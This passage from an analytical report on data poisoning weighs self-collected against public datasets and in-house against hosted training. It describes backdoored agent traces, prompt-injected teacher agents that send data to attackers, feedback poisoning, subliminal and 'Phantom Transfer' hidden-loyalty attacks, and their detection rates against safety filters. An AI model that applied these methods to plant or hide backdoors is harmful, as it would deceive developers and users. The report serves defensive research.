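In the first threat model, the attacker is a data supplier who delivers poisoned traces. The τ-Bench training set had about 4,000 clean traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect and adding 80 produced an attack success rate of 1.02%, but adding 100 raised it to 97.13%. For WebArena, the researchers mixed poisoned examples into a set of about 45,000 from another group's dataset. The attack first succeeded with 225 poisoned examples, and with 454 its success rate was 99.1%.

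The poisoned agents still looked useful. With 200 poisoned traces, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters completed 35.4% of the τ-Bench tasks, compared with 22.6% before fine-tuning. The same model trained on clean data completed 41.7%. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean agents' task success as matching. That slightly overstates this result, but the six-point gap could be due to chance because the test had only 115 tasks. A developer with no clean model for comparison would probably think the training had succeeded.

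In the second threat model, a developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and every time on WebArena after fine-tuning on a clean version of the data that had carried the poison. A detector based on unusual changes in the model's weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks. The starting models were heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% and 25%, so a weaker backdoor might not have lasted as well. A vetted dataset would not have helped this developer, because the backdoor was already in the downloaded model.

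Only the third threat model involves data that the developer collects itself. The attacker adds instructions to a web page or tool output that the teacher uses, without touching the dataset. These instructions tell the teacher to send information to the attacker's server. If the teacher follows them, the program records this as part of a normal trace, and the student learns from it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on τ-Bench and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on WebArena.

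| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 200 of about 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.61% | 0.60% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.77% | 16.27% |

The students sometimes followed the attacker's instructions even before fine-tuning, but did so much more often afterwards. The trigger was the same text that had misled the teacher, so the attacker would also need to place it where the finished agent would read it. The researchers controlled how often the teacher encountered the altered text. On the open web, this would depend on how many of the visited pages the attacker could change.

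The WebArena traces had to pass a quality check before entering the training set. One model described the goal of each series of actions, and another kept only the series that made sense for their goals. Many poisoned traces passed, probably because the models checked whether the agent's actions were coherent, not whether they were safe.

Boisvert and colleagues then tested four safety classifiers as filters. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

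| Classifier | Supplied traces, τ-Bench | Supplied traces, WebArena | Altered tools, τ-Bench | Altered pages, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.19% / 0.62% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.46% / 9.32% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

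AprielGuard did well against the altered web pages, where the traces contained the attacker's instructions in plain text. Nothing else in the table would be much use. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench data, largely because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card details.

The researchers argue that enough poison would remain after filtering for the attack to succeed. On τ-Bench, the filter that caught the most would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned traces, and 100 had been enough in the first threat model. The argument is weaker for WebArena, where AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. That is more than the 225 that first had any effect but fewer than the 454 that almost always worked. The researchers did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so the actual success rate is unknown.

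### Poison from contributors and users

Many developers collect training data by inviting people to contribute examples or by using conversations from their own chatbots. Furukawa and Oprea studied an attack that threatens both methods, in which a contributor makes the model repeat other people's questions. In their main experiments, they added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones. The attacker knew the general subject, such as maths, but not the contents of the dataset or which model the developer would fine-tune.

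Poisoning caused much more leakage when contributors had more control over the data. In one test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model leaked 8.44% of the clean questions when the attacker could submit both questions and answers, but only 3.49% when the attacker had to talk to the developer's chatbot, which wrote the answers. The rate without poison was 2.38%. A developer can reduce the risk by generating the answers itself. Training the model to predict only the answers also reduced leakage, although poisoning still increased it in most cases.

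The researchers tried to filter out the poison by running three detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and an LLM judge on complete examples. Five of these ten settings caught no poison. The best setting overall examined only the answers and caught 38.8% of the poison. Another caught 40%, but about 98% of the items it flagged were clean. The LLM judge caught 4.1%, perhaps because it was checking for quality and safety problems that these examples didn't have.

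This attack is a particularly good argument for public data because it reveals what other contributors wrote, and a published dataset has no secret questions to reveal. A model trained on public data could still have some other backdoor.

User feedback gives outsiders even less control, since they can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that this can be enough to poison a model. The attacker writes prompts that make the model give a false answer about half the time, and votes for that answer when it appears. When the developer later trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer.

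In the main experiment, Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned to make the model treat an invented animal as real, and the rest were ordinary feedback. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The rate reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the test question. The model's general ability hardly changed. In a similar experiment with false financial news, agreement with the false claims rose from 34% to about 81%. It was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones.

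The model rarely repeated the invented facts when it had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of those answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming was a bigger problem. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

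The training method also seems to matter. Most of these results come from KTO, which trains a model on single answers that users have marked as good or bad. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers reported an effect of only 11% on the multiple-choice questions. They call the two methods comparable, but DPO appears to have been considerably more resistant in this test.

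Feedback can be harmful even when users don't write the answers. The NSA recommends handling it with the same security standards as other training data. A developer could also limit how many votes it uses from each account, which would force an attacker to create more accounts.

### What a private collection offers

None of these experiments compared a self-collected dataset with a vetted public one. They show that accepting data from strangers is risky, but a developer collecting its own data can instead hire contractors it knows, test their work and restrict its agents to approved websites and tools. The NSA traces the weakness of web-scale datasets to curators and collectors who "do not have control over the data". A company that controls every source could be safer than one that downloads a public crawl.

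A private collector can also record who submitted each item, whereas a web crawl often provides no reliable record of who wrote a page. Knowing the submitter makes even a mediocre filter more useful. Suppose one account submitted all 100 poisoned examples in a dataset like Furukawa and Oprea's. A filter that performed as well as their best detector would flag about 39 of these examples and 66 clean ones. If the clean ones came from dozens of different people, the account with 39 flags would stand out, and the developer could remove everything it had submitted. An attacker could avoid this by using many accounts, but that becomes difficult if the developer checks contributors' identities.

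Secrecy is another possible advantage of self-collected data, because attacks are harder to prepare when a company keeps its sources and filters private. With a public dataset, an attacker can read the same documentation that helps honest inspectors and learn which sources the publisher uses and how its filters work. If the publisher releases its quality classifier, the attacker can also test poison against it before posting anything.

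Keeping a dataset secret offers little protection when the public can contribute to it. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker prepared the poison with a different, smaller model and older public datasets on similar subjects, and the attack still worked. Boisvert and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the standard format for an agent's actions but had no access to the developer's data or model. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* needed only an ordinary user's access. Secrecy also doesn't protect against employees who know the sources, and it keeps outsiders from noticing any poison those employees add.

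For many purposes a developer has to collect its own data, because a public dataset is unlikely to show an agent how to use a company's internal tools, or what that company's customers think of its answers. The developer could use public data for pretraining and collect its own data only for these narrower tasks, where the dataset is small enough for people to check the contributors and many of the examples. Using a public dataset still means trusting whoever collected it. The Allen Institute gathered and cleaned much of Dolma 3 itself before publishing it, so a developer who trains on Dolma 3 relies on the institute's staff and suppliers as well as on the outsiders who have examined the result.

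## The case for training on an outside platform

Anyone who breaks into the machines used for training can change the data, the training software or the partly trained weights, so starting with clean data isn't enough to make a training run safe. Many developers have little experience protecting a large cluster of processors, and they can use an outside training platform instead of running their own. How much security they gain depends on which parts of the work they hand over.

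### Who can change what

The simplest arrangement is to rent machines. The customer installs its own training software, copies its data over and takes the finished weights away. The host maintains the building, the hardware and the software that divides the machines among customers. It does not need to read the customer's files, but it usually could unless the customer uses confidential computing, which relies on special hardware meant to hide data and weights from the host. NVIDIA publishes one such design. The customer still has to choose safe software packages, install updates and protect its passwords.

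A managed fine-tuning service handles much more of the training process. The customer uploads examples, chooses a base model and perhaps adjusts a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Some services return the weights, while others only let the customer send prompts to the finished model. A customer without the weights can't inspect the model's internals for a backdoor.

A developer can also spread a training run across machines owned by many volunteers or firms. In a common version, each participant trains on part of the data and sends back an update (a list of proposed changes to the weights), and the developer averages the updates.

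| Arrangement | What the customer can read and change | What the host can read and change |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Data, training software and weights | In principle, everything on the machines |
| Managed fine-tuning | Its own data, a few settings and sometimes the finished weights | Data, training software and weights |
| Many volunteers or firms | Data, weights and the rule for combining updates | Each participant can read the current weights and its share of the data, and can falsify its own update |

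A false update can damage the model even if all the data is clean. Suppose 99 participants propose raising one weight by 0.01, and a dishonest one proposes lowering it by 5. The average change is:

(99 × 0.01 − 5) / 100 = −0.0401

One participant out of a hundred has reversed the direction of the change. If the developer limited every proposal to 0.02 in either direction, the average would be +0.0097, close to what the honest participants proposed. But an attacker who ran many of the machines could still do harm with small changes. Spreading a run across many participants gives a developer more computing power but requires trusting more strangers, so the security case for outside platforms depends on rented machines and managed services.

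### What a specialist may do better

Good security is expensive, and a host can spread the cost across its customers. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A start-up with ten employees can't spare that many people, but a host with a thousand customers can. A host that finds a flaw can also fix it on every machine it owns. In a report on the theft of model weights, RAND calls avoiding significant security gaps "highly challenging" and recommends a broad set of practices, but a small team will probably manage only some of them.

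A host can also isolate each training run by starting it on a freshly installed machine, keeping customers apart and blocking any internet connections that training doesn't need. Blocking those connections would have stopped reinforcement learning from strengthening the backdoor that Lai and colleagues studied.

Keeping training separate from the customer's own network may also help. An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop might find a direct connection to an in-house cluster, but would need a separate login for an outside platform. The platform can record every change in a log that the customer's staff can't edit, and require a second person to approve each run. These controls make it harder for one dishonest employee to swap a file just before training, although the employee who prepares the data could still poison it before the upload. The customer also takes on the risk that the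 host is dishonest or gets breached.

### Break-ins through software

Break-ins show how vulnerable self-run systems can be, although most known attackers wanted passwords or computing power. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index where Python programmers usually get software. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, relied on a package of the same name from its own index, but the installer gave priority to the public version.

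According to PyTorch, people who installed its nightly test version on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. If a program loaded the package, it copied system details, the keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. The cloud security company Wiz (2022) reported that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

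PyTorch's account mentions no change to training data or weights. A managed service would probably have been unaffected, because the stable versions were safe and a host has little reason to use nightly test versions for its customers. A customer who rented a machine and installed the nightly version on it would still have been exposed.

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that both were gone from PyPI within an hour. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or 244 an hour, and the attackers captured at most 50 batches of stolen data. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but Microsoft's public code repository has no release matching the first version, so the attackers may have uploaded it directly to PyPI.

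The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. It collected credentials for other services, including the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face and the storage and machine-learning services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Read doesn't report any altered data or weights. But training on Azure would not necessarily have protected a developer, because the code could have stolen their credentials for the platform. If any of those credentials allowed changes to stored files, the thief could have poisoned the dataset without breaching any of Azure's defences.

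Blocking outgoing connections would have contained this theft, since the code sent everything to one web address and didn't retry if that failed. Torchtriton would have been harder to contain because it sent the files inside DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Many networks allow these queries even when they block other traffic.

Microsoft (2026) described three more break-ins in August. All of them involved AI software that was exposed to the internet:

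- LiteLLM passes requests from an organisation's programs to AI providers. The attackers copied its keys, used the database login they found to collect more, and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They also removed other attackers' mining software.
- RAGFlow finds documents for a model to use in its answers. The attackers altered the program so that it would send them any new provider key a user entered.
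- Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks. The attackers probably bypassed the login, then created a task that installed mining software and searched neighbouring programs for keys.

None of these was a training run, and Microsoft reports no changes to training data or weights. But if an organisation used a tool like Kestra to prepare its training data, the same access could be enough to poison that data. With a managed service, the customer wouldn't have to run such tools for training, though it might still need a gateway like LiteLLM for its other programs. Much of Microsoft's advice is basic: install updates, require a login and keep management pages off the public internet. A small team may neglect these steps, which a competent host takes routinely.

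A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw threatened a model more directly. NVIDIA had released NemoClaw as a safer way to run AI agents, but SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) reports that a single visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the developer's local model server. The security company Oasis discovered the flaw and reported it to NVIDIA before publishing, and there is no known attack that used it. The flaw affected the local server, so a model on a remote server would probably have been out of reach.

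### Tampering through hardware

An attacker with enough control over a machine can change the model itself. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this with NVIDIA. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes their warning that an attacker could change weights in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed". The developer could check the file's content hash, find that it matched, and still run an altered model. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), the easiest target is the machine's software, such as its operating system and graphics drivers. A subtle change could make the model write insecure code.

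The researchers altered the weights of a model that was answering questions, not one in training. Weights also sit in memory during training, so the same access would presumably allow someone to alter them. The next saved copy of the model would include the change, although later training might undo it.

Ordinary malicious software may be enough to corrupt a model. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test at their security company, Stealthium, in which a malicious Python module rewrote weights in a graphics processor's memory and corrupted the model's answers. The poisoned agent-framework releases only stole credentials, but a similar package could in principle rewrite weights instead.

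Moving to a host doesn't avoid these problems, because hosts use much the same hardware. Eclypsium has also warned about flaws in the management controller of NVIDIA's DGX servers. Administrators use this small built-in computer to control a server remotely, and a backdoor there could reach the training data as well as the model. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* reported similar weaknesses in other servers. Large hosts are more likely than small teams to look for such flaws. Eclypsium says that leading AI cloud providers use its product to verify their hardware, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

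Shared hardware adds a risk that developers with their own machines can avoid. GPUHammer, an attack from the University of Toronto, lets one user of a graphics processor damage another user's data by causing electrical interference that flips bits in memory the attacker can't access. The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* reports that this reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. The researchers flipped a bit in a weight's exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its size. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the first bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Almost any test of the model would reveal such crude sabotage.

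Two other teams went further and took control of the whole host machine, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Their attacks work only if a protective memory setting is off, as it is by default. A specialist is more likely to have turned it on, but also rents machines to strangers who might try the attack. Customers can pay for sole use of a machine during the run, but the host still has to make sure that the previous customer left nothing in the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Eclypsium lists this as a challenge on shared machines.

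None of these incidents or demonstrations directly compares hosted and in-house training. That would require the number of serious break-ins per year among developers of similar size, some using a host and some using their own machines. Without those figures, the claim that a specialist is safer rests mainly on its larger staff and budget, not on a record of fewer break-ins. Attackers may also try harder to get into a host, because one success could give them access to many customers.

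### Poison in the uploaded data

Moving the training run to an outside platform doesn't protect against poison already in the uploaded data, unless the host screens that data. If the firm in the cooking example uploaded its poisoned questions and answers to a perfectly secure data centre, the resulting assistant would still praise the custard. Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts would work there too.

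A company that rents out machines normally doesn't read its customers' files, so it won't screen them for poison. A fine-tuning service has to process every example anyway, and it has a reason to check them, since a customer might try to train the service's model to comply with harmful requests. Some providers look for content that breaks their usage rules. This might catch poison that contains dangerous instructions, but it wouldn't catch poison that breaks no rule, such as text praising custard.

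Safety checks can also miss damaging poison, such as the malicious supplier's traces in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. A host using similar classifiers would probably do no better, and the customer could run them itself before uploading anything.

A host receives data from many customers, so it may still notice signs of poisoning that a single customer can't. If a supplier sold the same poisoned examples to ten firms, the host could find the copies by comparing content hashes across uploads. The copies wouldn't prove tampering, since firms often use the same public datasets, but the host could examine them more closely. It would need permission to compare customers' data, and firms with confidential records might refuse.

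Customers who want to rely on this screening should ask what the host looks for and what it does with the items it flags. If it removes them without telling the customer, the customer won't learn that a supplier or employee has tampered with the data, and may use the same source again.

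## Can a filter find poison that looks harmless?

Most poison contains something a careful reader would object to, such as a false claim, an out-of-place phrase or a command that sends data to a stranger's server. Since 2025, however, researchers have built datasets that change a model's preferences even though no single example looks wrong. A filter that looks for suspicious examples may find none in such a dataset.

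### How a preference can pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any output that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. Program code and written-out reasoning can carry traits in the same way. Cloud's team also passed on harmful behaviour through a badly behaved teacher's reasoning.

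The teacher and student usually have to be made from the same base model. *Subliminal learning across models*, a 2025 report by another team, notes that Cloud's team saw some transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but none between unrelated families of models. This protects a company whose base model is secret but does little for a developer who fine-tunes a published model, because an attacker can download the same one. The attacker would also need a lot of data. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

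Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers which, added to the activations, shifts the model's behaviour in a particular direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as:

teacher's vector = average activations with the trait instruction − average activations with a neutral instruction

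Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, while fine-tuning on numbers from a neutral teacher did not. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the shift after fine-tuning removed more than half of the student's trait-related behaviour. The vector therefore accounts for much of the effect but, as the researchers acknowledge, not all of it.

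This also suggests why the trait rarely transfers from one model to another. Adding the vector has an obvious effect, such as more mentions of owls, and many small side effects on unrelated text. Deleting the mentions of owls leaves the side effects, which differ between models.

The training method may matter too. Blank and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they trained every weight instead, the effect disappeared in all three models they tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) takes a similar view. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* counters that the effect appears however many weights LoRA adds, given suitable training settings.

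Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation that doesn't require a shared base. They compare how probable a model finds an answer with and without an instruction that describes the trait:

correlation with the trait = log P(answer, given prompt and instruction) − log P(answer, given prompt)

If the instruction is to love owls, the answer "owls" to a question about favourite animals has a high value. An unrelated example has a value slightly above or below zero. The researchers argue that many examples slightly above zero can together move a model towards the trait. To test this, they selected examples from existing preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. A model trained on their selection began to reply in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled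 *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add that examples selected using one model can influence a different one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations average 0 for clean examples and 0.05 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A filter set to remove the 5% of clean examples with the highest correlations would catch only about 5.5% of the poisoned ones. But the correlations of 10,000 poisoned examples would add up to about 500, while the total for 10,000 clean ones would rarely be above 200 or below -200. A defender who knows which trait to look for could therefore easily tell the two datasets apart, even though the individual examples are hard to distinguish. So a better judge can't entirely remove the limits of judging examples one at a time.

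### An attack that crosses between models

*Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised) adapts subliminal learning to more ordinary data. In its threat model, a laboratory fine-tunes a model on prompts and answers to make it more concise, but an attacker has tampered with the data so that the model also comes to favour some person, country or religion. The researchers chose the attacker's goal with hidden loyalties in mind. The laboratory screens the data before training and audits the model afterwards.

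The prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. The researchers instructed a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to favour the target, and it answered the prompts briefly. They then deleted answers that seemed to refer to the target, leaving mostly replies about everyday subjects such as grammar, arithmetic and packing lists.

The four main targets were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader, president or country. The attack success rate was the share of answers that named the target.

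Across all students and targets, the rate averaged 51% with data from Gemma-3 and 37% with data from GPT-4.1, compared with less than 1% after training on clean data. The results varied widely by target and student. GPT-4.1's pro-Catholic data worked 96% of the time on another copy of GPT-4.1, but its pro-Stalin data worked at most 2% of the time on any student. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 would not adopt the pro-Stalin role. In later tests with Gemma-3's data, the pro-Reagan attack succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B but only 6% of the time on Gemma-4-12B.

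This attack works across model families, which suggests that it differs from the one with owls and numbers. *Subliminal learning across models*, the researchers' first report on it, acknowledges that the attack isn't strictly subliminal, since answers to open-ended questions can keep faint associations with the target. For example, an early dataset that favoured New York included better public transport as a response to climate change. Some readers of the report preferred the term "subtle generalization". The distinction matters for defence because a different model might be able to recognise associations that exist in the world, even though such associations can also influence many models.

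### What the filters caught

*Phantom Transfer* counts eleven defences, although one of them is a baseline that removes a random tenth of the data. The other ten are:

- two word-count filters and two LLM judges, each in a basic and an informed version
- paraphrasing of every answer by another model
- four methods that look for unusual embeddings
- a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison.

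The informed judge received a description of the target, the attack method and the teacher, along with signs to look for. The informed word-count filter compared the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset. A real developer would have neither that information nor a clean version to compare against.

The researchers first checked that these filters could catch other kinds of poison. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

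| Control dataset | Word counts | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word, basic filters | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona, informed filters | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| A dataset about Israeli dishes that also changes wider behaviour, informed filters | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Two datasets with answers in a hidden code, informed judge | Not tested | 100% / 0% |

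The judge for the coded answers was a larger model and had the codebook, so that result shows only that a judge can recognise a code it already knows. Still, the filters clearly worked on poison with something visible to find. They did far worse on Gemma-3's *Phantom Transfer* datasets, where the true positive rates were:

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
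| Word counts, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word counts, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| LLM judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| LLM judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

Every filter caught less than 6% of the poison. On clean data, the basic word-count filter removed 3.6% of the examples and the basic judge removed 7.8%, a larger share than the judge removed from any poisoned dataset.

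The informed judge did poorly partly because of how the researchers made the data. They had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with a similar explanation of the attack, to delete suspicious answers. When used as a defence, the judge was therefore mostly checking text that it had already passed. A real attacker could prepare data the same way, so the weakness is real, but a developer might do better with a judge that the attacker didn't have.

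A reader of *Subliminal learning across models* gave a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, an explanation of the method and 1,000 examples from each of five early datasets, with the most obvious examples removed. The model identified the themes of three datasets, New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom, but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had earlier asked the same model about those three datasets without explaining the method, and it got only Stalin right. These were informal tests with very few attempts, but they suggest that a capable judge can sometimes find the theme of a whole dataset even if most of the items look innocent.

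The researchers then trained all four students on the data left after each treatment. The table gives the average success rate over the four targets.

| Treatment of Gemma-3's data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Removal of a random tenth | 56% |
| Word counts, basic | 52% |
| Word counts, informed | 53% |
| LLM judge, basic | 53% |
| LLM judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

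Removing data at random can hardly have strengthened the attack, so the rise from 51% to 56% suggests how much the results vary by chance. The informed judge's small reduction is within that range. The researchers also describe the reduction from paraphrasing as marginal, which seems too pessimistic, because paraphrasing cut the average by about a third compared with random removal. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Reagan, the rate was 24% after paraphrasing and 78% after random removal. But for the same model and the United Kingdom, it was 52% after paraphrasing and 36% after random removal. Paraphrasing works too unevenly for a developer to rely on it.

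The researchers tested the remaining defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. After filtering with the four embedding methods, the attack still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time. The classifier had an even greater advantage than the informed judge because it was trained on labelled samples of the same poison. It stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

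Even with this training, the classifier was poor at recognising the poison. It sorted examples into five classes, one for clean data and one for each target, and got about 40% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Its F1 score was 0.60 for the pro-Stalin data, the only attack it stopped, and no higher than 0.42 for the other targets. A more accurate classifier might stop other attacks, but a developer would need samples of the poison to train it.

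### How much depends on the set-up

In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. If a filter removes 6% of such a dataset, the rest is still all poison, so it's no surprise that the attack still worked. There were also no clean examples to remove by mistake, so the researchers had to measure false positives on separate data. The tests show that the filters couldn't recognise the poison, but they don't show how much harm it would do in a mostly clean dataset.

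Other experiments suggest that diluting the poison with clean data weakens the attack considerably. The researchers found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. This differs from the backdoor that took about 250 documents regardless of corpus size. A follow-up article, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), reports that even a half-and-half mixture of clean data and the researchers' most potent poison had no effect.

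A reader of that article offers a plausible explanation. Clean examples pull the model back towards its ordinary preferences, so they counteract poison that changes those preferences in general, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean data.

The researchers' own backdoor fits this explanation. They designed it to make the student favour Catholicism only when a question mentions a certain politician. It worked in all four students even though half of the 50,000 examples were clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented it. But when they swapped the roles of the politician and the religion, the attack worked much less well.

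The attack's success also depends on the target. When the researchers tried 30 public figures with Gemma-3 models, most of the success rates barely changed. In the largest model, 19 rates rose by less than ten percentage points, while Neil Armstrong's rose by 54 and Nelson Mandela's by 48. Figures the model was already positive about tended to be easier targets, but not reliably, so an attacker couldn't count on success with a particular person.

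All the answers also had to be short. After training, GPT-4.1's replies to a set of test questions averaged about 33 characters, down from 273. Some developers want a terse model, but many would reject a dataset of answers this short even if they didn't suspect poison.

The poisoned models also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean data from Gemma-3 and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the data. A developer who ran routine tests might therefore notice a problem without being able to tell what it was.

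The researchers did not test whether people could spot the poison. They saw nothing suspicious in the samples, but a reviewer who read several hundred answers in a row might notice a recurring tone that is not noticeable in any single answer. The researchers trained the open-weight students with LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the attack works when training changes every weight.

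### What the choice of prompts implies for filtering

The poison worked much better in answers to open-ended prompts. The researchers had a model rate how open-ended each Alpaca prompt was, from questions with one reasonable answer to requests such as telling a story. They trained Gemma-3 on 5,000 poisoned examples that favoured Catholicism. When the examples used the most open-ended prompts, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts. A teacher model that writes a story has many more choices of subject, tone and wording than one that converts a temperature, so it has more ways to express a preference.

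The researchers didn't test a filter based on this result, so its implications for prompt filtering are an inference. A filter that looked for suspicious prompts would have found nothing in the main attack, because the prompts were ordinary and all the poison was in the answers. Sorting prompts by how open-ended they are could still help. A developer could accept outside answers to narrow questions and have a trusted model write new answers to the open-ended ones. *Subliminal learning across models* mentions regenerating a whole dataset as an alternative to filtering, but notes that this isn't always possible. Regenerating only the riskiest part would take less compute.

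This would reduce the risk but probably not remove it, because poisoned answers to narrow questions had some effect when the researchers combined them with open-ended ones. Deleting the open-ended prompts altogether would also remove the examples of stories, advice and explanations that an assistant needs.

This attack should be harder to carry out in RLVR, because the attacker can't supply the answers. However, *Phantom Transfer* did not test reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues showed that a poisoned RLVR prompt can do harm in other ways.

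### Checking the dataset as a whole

If the signal is spread over thousands of examples, it makes sense to look for it in all of them together. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this with a method called SALVE. They reason that if a hidden instruction shaped the teacher's answers, no other instruction should make those answers more probable. SALVE therefore searches for the instruction s that minimises:

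average loss = average of −log P(answer, given prompt and s)

The method first adjusts a block of numbers that takes the place of the instruction, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then has the same model put those numbers into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that best help the model predict the data. This gives the developer a readable guess at the hidden instruction before training any student model.

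Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on sets of 10,000 number sequences generated by teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and a similar earlier method did so in 17. A language model that read examples and repeatedly proposed instructions never succeeded, which suggests that showing the data to an LLM judge would not have been enough. SALVE also recovered hidden traits from selections of real preference data, even when the model that selected the data was not the one to be trained on it.

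This is probably the most promising result for filtering. SALVE can't identify which examples to delete, but a developer could use it to reject an entire delivery. It may work less well on *Phantom Transfer*'s data. The mathematical argument assumes that nobody has filtered the teacher's answers, but *Phantom Transfer* filtered its teacher's answers heavily. The signal would also be much fainter in a mostly clean dataset than in the number experiments, where the biased teacher wrote every example.

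Other approaches are at an earlier stage. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that gradients, the changes that examples would make to a model's weights, show promise for detecting the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews two ways to limit the damage. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction describing the trait in the training examples, so the developer has to know or guess the trait. Consensus decoding combines several datasets for the same task and works when only a minority carry the trait.

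### Questioning the finished model

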